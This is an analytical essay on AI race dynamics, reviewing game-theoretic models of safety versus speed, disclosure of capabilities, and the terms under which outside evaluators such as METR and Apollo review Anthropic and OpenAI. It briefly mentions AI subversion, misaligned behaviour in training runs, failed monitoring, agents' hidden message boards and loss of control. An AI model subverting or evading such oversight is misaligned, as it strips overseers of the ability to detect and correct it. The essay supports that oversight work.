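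If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead and the enmity between the teams, e. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To draw level, the second team has to set its own safety Δ lower, which would give it a payoff of s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore be only as safe as s = Δ/e before its rival finds it worthwhile to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 60%.

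Armstrong and colleagues average these risks over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| µ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More enmity never makes a case safer, because a team that hates losing will accept more risk to avoid it. Adding teams usually increases the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the second row rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. A team that wins only a fifth of the time has less to lose by making its AI dangerous, and the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability. But if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams reduce the risk because a weak and reckless team is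 less likely to win. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%.

Disclosure can raise or lower the risk. In the second row, suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.6. If these are private, the leader knows it is strong and chooses a safety level of 0.9, so the risk is 10%. If they become public, the leader sees that its lead is only 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. Now suppose the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.1. If these are private, the leader fears a stronger rival and runs a 50% risk. Once it knows that its rival is far behind, the risk falls to 10%.

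When enmity and µ are both low, public information about teams' capabilities can be safer than private information, as the table's third row shows. Armstrong and colleagues write in their summary that the more teams know about each other's capabilities, the greater the danger, but they acknowledge later in the paper that this is too simple.

In the model from "Racing to the Precipice", a race is always at least as safe when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, as when they know only their own or everyone's. "Racing to the Precipice" suggests that AI research in 2013 was close to this state of ignorance, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Reviewers who measure a project's capabilities would reduce that ignorance, which could make the race in the model more dangerous. But the model leaves out the main purpose of outside review,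 which is to find out how likely a project's AI is to cause a disaster. Every team in the model already knows this exactly, whereas the team in the opening example needs reviewers because it does not.

### When disclosure makes a race safer

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the payoffs and the choice of safety but added luck. In their model, with k for each state's score, the first of two states wins with probability

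1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 1, a state that gets 0.1 ahead by cutting corners raises its chance of winning only from 50% to 52%. If m is 10, its chance rises to 73%. As m grows without limit, any lead, however small, guarantees victory, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the race is more dangerous with public capabilities than with private ones when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. When luck plays a large part, two states that know they are close gain little from cutting corners, so as m falls they become careful faster than states that cannot see each other's capabilities. But a state that knows it is weak still cuts corners, and luck gives it a better chance of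 winning with a dangerous system.

Disclosure does not always do much harm, even in a perfectly decisive race. At those settings, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public.

Emery, Park and Trager applied this to AI in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an early draft of the same work. If developers can reach transformative AI by running known algorithms on more computers, a small advantage may be decisive, and companies would reduce the risk by hiding their performance. If nobody knows which approach will work, luck matters more and disclosure is safer. It is hard to say which case describes AI now. Epoch's finding that the leading model changes every few weeks would fit either a close race or one in which luck plays a large part.

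*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly represents uncertainty with a number, σ. Suppose one of two equally capable countries races while the other pauses. At the safety level the model assumes for a racing country, its formulas give the racer an 82% chance of winning if σ is 0.1, but only 54% if σ is 1. A government therefore has less reason to race when it is less sure that speed will bring victory.

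Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's choices affect everyone's safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers tend to be weaker teams that took more risks, and each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. Dropping the assumption seems realistic for AI, since a company in second place can still lose control of its agents. Publishing designs could increase the danger by giving the runners-up more powerful systems.

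They illustrate their results with older technology races. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. They argue that credible disclosure of the Soviet Union's real strength might have prevented a dangerous race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in October 1957, instead increased competition by proving to the Americans that their rival was slightly ahead. The United States hurried to catch up and launched its own satellite four months later.

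The missile example is weaker than it looks, because the United States kept building after it learned that it was far ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Both cases are also better evidence about speed and spending than about how much safety governments gave up.

Disclosure may be more useful when rivals can respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to approach a rising safety threshold, and either can cause a disaster that harms both. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which sets out the model, assumes that outsiders can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay, when it deploys them. This assumption is reasonable for today's companies, and the delay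 gives a firm time to break an understanding to go slower before its rival notices. Outside reviewers could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

### Showing restraint without exposing secrets

Countries that want to slow down together also need some way to see what each other is doing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. That argument assumes superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They answer that if this is true, a race could provoke a war, because the losing side would have reason to attack first. The winner might also lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army, and whoever kept control of it could overpower their own country's democracy.

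They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The table shows one country's payoffs in their example.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

A country does better by holding back if its rival holds back (10 rather than 2), and by racing if its rival races (1 rather than 0). It is therefore stable for both countries to hold back or for both to race, and which one happens depends on what each believes about the other. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), so p must be above 1/9, or about 11%.

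The threshold is this low because holding back together is worth 10. If it were worth only 3, each country would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth less than 2, racing would be better whatever the other country did, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race this way. In its model, each country cares about its capability relative to its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses security. Two governments with the same information could therefore disagree about which game they are playing because one fears disaster more and the other fears defeat more.

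A second example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much the decision to build can depend on belief. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks that if it does not build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. If it could check on China well enough to bring the 20% below 10%, it would do better to wait.

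But checking can expose secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this point from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why countries sign so few arms control treaties when weapons are so expensive. Coe and Vaynman argue that a country must reveal enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that it becomes less secure. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it has no weapons of one kind may see which other kinds it has. If no amount of access is both convincing and safe, two countries may prefer to keep arming.

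This trade-off is easiest to manage when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not spread throughout the army and economy. General-purpose AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a superintelligence project, because they expect it to look different from ordinary AI work. They suggest governments could protect some secrets by training such systems away from the sites where the military runs its AI.

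That seems optimistic for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, whose most advanced systems are developed from the models they sell. An inspector might find it hard to tell when an ordinary training run had become a superintelligence project. A separate government programme, which is closer to what Katzke and Futerman had in mind, would be easier to identify.

A single project faces the same trade-off when it wants to convince its rival that it is waiting for a review. It can probably prove this without revealing much about its design, for example by letting evaluators confirm that a training run has stopped. Proving that the design is safe could require revealing much more.

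### Safety methods, capability levels and designs

Some things a reviewer might publish are riskier than others, which arguments about openness often overlook. In the 2013 model, suppose that µ is 2, enmity is 1, and everyone knows that the leader's capability is 1.8 and the rival's is 1.0. The leader is 0.8 ahead and runs a 20% risk. If publishing the leader's design raises the rival's capability to 1.6, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

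Sharing a safety method has the opposite effect. Suppose the lead is still 0.2, but a new method lets both teams get the same safety for half the loss of speed. The second team would have to give up twice as much safety to draw level, so the leader can be twice as safe without being overtaken. The risk then falls from 80% to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider this case, but it follows from their reasoning. Because the benefit depends on both teams having the method, even a selfish leader has a reason to share it.

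In practice, safety methods cannot always be separated from advances in capability. A technique that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and publishing the technique may reveal how the developer trains its models. The total research transparency in Plan A would release designs along with safety methods, so it could make every project safer but also shrink the leader's lead.

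The effects of publishing capability levels are the hardest to judge. Publishing them does not show a rival how to build anything, but it can change how much risk the rival takes. METR's assessment, for example, showed competitors that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising almost twice as fast as before. Under these models, that news might lead a distant competitor to stop trying to catch up by cutting corners, or it might lead a close and hostile one to take more risks.

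A review's conclusion can also reveal how much time a rival has. If evaluators announce that a superintelligence is ready to launch, the rival learns that it has very little time left. If they announce a serious flaw, the rival learns that the leader will be delayed and may be possible to overtake. A project could reduce both effects by agreeing with its evaluators on when they will publish, provided that it cannot use the agreement to hide a bad result. Evaluators should probably publish safety findings sooner when they apply to other developers' systems, since a rival may be about to make the same mistake.

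### Untested assumptions

Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or the importance of capability for real AI companies, so the percentages in these models are not forecasts. The models are more useful for showing which facts would change the answer. If decisiveness turned out to be low, for example, the case for hiding capabilities would be much weaker.

The shape of the trade-off between safety and speed is another guess. Armstrong and colleagues, like Emery-Xu and colleagues, assume that every unit of safety slows progress by the same amount. In practice, a company might make its first safety improvements with almost no delay, and some safety work makes a model more useful. If so, even a close race might leave room for a fair amount of safety. But the last precautions before launching a superintelligence could slow progress far more.

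*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race to AGI, acknowledges two further simplifications. It has only two players, who are identical, although private companies and smaller states may also be racing. The players also learn about safety at a fixed rate, however much they spend on it. The second simplification matters here because one purpose of outside review is to speed up that learning.

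The models of disclosure also treat information as either secret or public. Real competitors choose what to reveal, and they bluff, as Khrushchev did. A company might exaggerate its progress to discourage a rival or attract investors, and a rival that suspected this might ignore its honest disclosures too. Independent reviewers could make those disclosures more believable, but none of these models includes such reviewers.

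*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experiment with a simplified race, in which players run AI companies and choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe round advances a company by 1 and an unsafe round by 1.5, and a race lasts nine rounds on average. People varied more in how they played than leading AI models did, and the models tended towards extreme strategies. This is a reason to doubt predictions that assume every competitor will reason alike. But a company that takes too many risks in this game can lose only its own winnings, while a misaligned superintelligence would also harm the companies that had been careful.

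## Who controls the review

Most readers of a confidential review never see the evidence, so they must judge the review partly by the terms on which the evaluators worked. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed on such terms with evaluators they had chosen themselves.

Those terms affect how much a clean report is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that evaluators would find two-thirds of such flaws without raising false alarms. If they report no flaw, the chance falls to about 13%. If the company can secretly remove half of the bad findings, the chance falls only to about 22%, because some clean reports will have been edited. If the evaluators can say when the company has removed something, a clean report without such a notice again lowers the chance to about 13%.

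### What the companies agreed

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

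METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, whereas evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. A newcomer can reasonably start with less, but an evaluator that hopes to move up has a reason not to annoy the company that decides whether it does. Anthropic has also engaged Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models and safeguards. When Anthropic announced this in September, it had not decided what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report.

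OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November for a first phase. Apollo Research will assess OpenAI's claims about subversion. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed.

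The terms are clearest for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news article, reports that OpenAI can limit Apollo's access for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, no end date reported | Six people for four months |
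| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk staff, with the exceptions above | Selected models, code, training data and records |
| Contact with staff | Much like that of a colleague | Pre-approved staff, and others if OpenAI is involved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
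| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance. METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain the effect |
| Funding | METR takes no money from AI companies | No terms reported |

Evaluators had already said what they thought such agreements should contain. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, sets five conditions:

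- Evaluators have full editorial control. The company does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and does not make their pay depend on what they find.
- Several organisations with different expertise take part, and can say where they disagree.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact material only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a limited time.
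- The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and they can count on their funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to the data of customers and other third parties.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Brundage, Kokotajlo and Jeremie Harris, who disagree about how secret a superintelligence project should be. Staff at METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed in a personal capacity. Evaluators want good terms for themselves, but a sceptical reader would want most of these conditions too.

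### Who decides what readers see

In September Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence." But two people familiar with the companies' private talks with evaluators told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. A week later Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

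The companies were worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch evaluators work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has since signed with both companies, so if they adopted the bar, it must apply to individuals. The worry has some basis, since METR (2026) disclosed two attempts by outsiders to break into its systems that year. In one, the outsiders stole a key for using public AI models. METR believes that no sensitive information was reached in either attempt. Both companies have made evaluators use company computers, which should reduce this risk without restricting what evaluators publish.

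Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

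OpenAI had not allowed that when METR and Redwood Research tested its monitoring for three weeks that summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers therefore could not tell whether the company had removed anything, much as in the second case in the calculation above. The evaluators expected more transparency in future, and Apollo's terms provide it.

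Even a publicly known redaction can make a finding less useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the company's acceleration. Knowing the causes of a speedup may help competitors, but it may also help show how dangerous the speedup is, so a rule that protects intellectual property will sometimes hide evidence about risk.

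Companies can also influence a report without using any formal power. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after hearing from OpenAI. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting, editing and redaction choices reflected a fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. A better contract would not remove that fear, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite anyone next time.

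### What "employee-like access" means

On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic by giving evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of this promise, and he also objects to how OpenAI describes it. The company presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary agreement, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds the claim about the accord plausible, but thinks that leaving out the stronger pledge makes OpenAI appear to be retreating from it. He hopes the first phase will lead to something better.

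Other critics object to the details. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem really able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews are important because employees "help you find your blind spots."

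Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning during training. Apollo would have to find a record of this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule is a reasonable precaution against rumours, but it gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish evidence that may exist only in people's memories.

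OpenAI answered that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that assessors have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

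The critics seem right that this is not employee-like access. But OpenAI's programme is more open in another respect, because METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. It can search the records, run new experiments and follow up on what it finds, so it does not depend on a list of claims from the company.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the promise, but it bars METR from seeing details of model architecture. Whether a model reasons in neuralese may depend on its architecture, so METR might still have to take the company's word on that. The letter's exceptions cover customers' and other third parties' data but do not mention architecture, so Anthropic probably falls short of the access condition unless its own risk staff cannot see the architecture either.

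### Whether employees will talk

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI actually fired him for spending months raising concerns about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

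Balesni gave a similar account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang did not describe her exit interview in her post, but she warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

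OpenAI denies all this. It says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes it as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but it has not explained further.

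Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI could have legal, ethical or practical reasons to keep the details of the firings private. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell who is right, and OpenAI's other employees may not be able to either. Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are confused and afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, an employee who does not know what the three researchers did wrong may decide it is safer to say very little to an evaluator.

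That would be a serious loss, because evaluators learn some things only from staff. For example, OpenAI's researchers told METR about the agents' earlier message boards, which the records of the July attack might not have shown.

The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its commitment to embedded evaluators and to set out clearly how employees could work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations and signed the four agreements six weeks later. The approved list makes the rules clearer, but it also means that someone who wants to raise a concern privately may have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

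The forum's letter only partly addresses this problem. It asks companies to allow candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but its protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators. A company could follow that clause and still dismiss an employee for helping the evaluators.

### Who pays

Accenture's role conflicts most clearly with the letter's conditions. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work directly, which the letter allows as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. But the letter also says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic itself lists economic and operational independence among four conditions for evaluators, and it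 is hard to see how Accenture meets that one.

This does not show that Faculty will hide anything. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. But readers who cannot see the evidence have no good way to tell whether a favourable report reflects Faculty's findings or protects a partnership. Anthropic says it chose direct funding because the work is urgent. It also says that no settled system for funding evaluators exists and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

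METR depends on AI companies for large amounts of free computing on their models, which a company could withdraw. It takes no money from them and says it cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Former insiders know where to look, so the letter asks evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest rather than avoid all connections.

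*The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good independently. Mowshowitz takes this as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, although he thinks its work at OpenAI looks much like a contractor's. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

### Too few evaluators

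METR's money is growing faster than its staff. An October CNBC story, reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. But Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said METR still struggles to hire enough researchers.

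The companies are much larger than METR. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports estimates by the research firm Glass.ai that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have more than 11,000 employees, of whom 373 work full time on safety, including 119 at Anthropic. The first three companies said the safety figures were too low. Even by Glass.ai's count, METR's entire staff is less than half the size of Anthropic's safety staff, and METR also has to examine other companies.

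"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He would still rather have the six than nobody, but he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own tests, and to leave some things unexamined. He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice.

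Krell is probably right about what six people can cover. Small teams can still find important faults, as three investigators did in the Hugging Face inquiry, but they are much less able to show that nothing is wrong, because they cannot look everywhere.

### Reporting without the power to delay

None of the reported terms lets an evaluator delay a training run, an internal deployment or a release. METR can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, and Apollo can report that OpenAI's claims are false, but the companies decide what to do next. The forum does not ask for this power in its letter either. The nearest equivalent in the letter is direct contact with the board, which could tell managers to wait.

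One reason not to give evaluators a veto is that they are small private organisations that no voter chose. Another is that companies would probably invite fewer of them in if they could halt a product worth billions. But without a veto, evaluators mostly have to rely on embarrassing the company, which can be slow. METR and Redwood finished testing OpenAI's monitoring on 11 August and published their summary ten weeks later, on 22 October. OpenAI says it made repairs in the meantime, so the review did some good before the summary was published. But a company that wanted to ignore such a report would have had ten weeks to act before the public knew.

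The reported terms also include no promise to wait if evaluators refute a claim. OpenAI says the new assessments complement its safety cases for training, so a bad result should at least weaken the argument for continuing. But even if Apollo finds that training rewarded subversion, OpenAI will still decide whether to stop the training.

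## Binding the rival to the same rules

OpenAI may ignore what Apollo finds, and so may any rival that OpenAI fears. A rule that applied to all of them could force a dangerous project to stop, and a team would also lose much less by waiting. Suppose the team in the opening example must spend six months on outside review, and its rival, four months behind, must do the same. The rival finishes its design in month four but cannot run it until month ten. The team runs its own design in month six, so it keeps its four-month lead.

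Binding a rival to the same rules works only if the rules cover every project that could plausibly win and somebody notices when a project breaks them. Both become harder as the group of rivals grows from a few American companies to include governments that distrust each other.

### Agreements between companies

In the second step of Amodei's September plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they let AI advance. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains how this might work. The companies would choose a checkpoint, such as the ability to break into a certain share of test software without human help. If a model reached it, the developer would have to pass agreed alignment checks before developing the model further or releasing it. The companies could also limit computing power, the design of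 training runs, or the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026). Some of their staff had already gone further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration in AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

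An agreement between rival companies to slow down may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without asking whether they did any good. One of these is an agreement whose only purpose is to limit what competitors produce. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that a court could put a coordinated pause in this category, because the companies would be promising each other not to build or release new models.

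The Supreme Court has already rejected safety as a reason to restrict competition. In 1978 it ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous.

Holland & Knight think that companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable. That would be useful but would not solve the problem, because the companies need to agree on the timetable. An existing law that protects joint research gives them only partial protection. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, looks for ways that antitrust policy could allow joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources, but none of these would make a company wait either.

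Amodei knew about the obstacle and suggested in a footnote that the government could mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. That worry is reasonable for a broad waiver, but one that covered only a fixed wait for safety tests, with officials present at the talks, would give the companies much less chance to serve their own interests.

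In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The promise did not depend on rivals making any commitment. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If OpenAI kept this promise, a careful leader would have one less rival to worry about and more time for review.

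It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by its charter. Even if it does, it would decide for itself whether the leader was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and if it thinks highly of its own safety work, it could easily find fault with the leader's. The charter says OpenAI would settle the details case by case. An agreement with a competitor to stop competing might also violate the Sherman Act.

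### What the law requires now

Amodei prefers to deal with this problem through regulation. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he calls it the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily." The American laws passed so far mostly require companies to publish and report information.

Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) summarises three state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports and protects employees who disclose safety concerns. The RAISE Act has similar requirements and creates an oversight office within the state's financial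 regulator. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. Its law, SB 315, requires yearly audits from 2028 of whether developers comply with their safeguards. The audits are useful against a company that breaks its promises. But Anthropic finished three internal models between July and October 2026, so a company could train several generations of models between audits.

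Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditing, but neither, as introduced, required developers to have an audit. SB 813, as first proposed, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could choose whether to apply. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest.

The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies with such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate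 a model, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

Those powers are strong over a model that a company wants to sell in Europe but much weaker over a training run in Texas, because the Act mostly exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A company that built a superintelligence for its own use might never sell it.

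The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the support of more of the leading American developers, but it isn't legally binding. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that stopped following it would face no penalty, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

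### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei outlined what he thinks Congress should require. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
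- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. Officials can block training and internal use as well as release.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve the next one.
- Developers may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

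The second principle would make the biggest difference to outside review, because bad findings could stop a training run even if the company wanted to continue. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, adds that officials would have to find the risk unacceptable and follow a defined administrative process. The tests would cover biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks, and would include attempts to steal a company's models and research secrets.

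The fourth principle is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A compulsory wait would give people time to study each new model before it helped build its successor. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend it.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version, which it calls an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. Even METR's shortest embedded exercise at Anthropic took three weeks, longer than the wait. METR's 11-week study would fit into 90 days but not 60.

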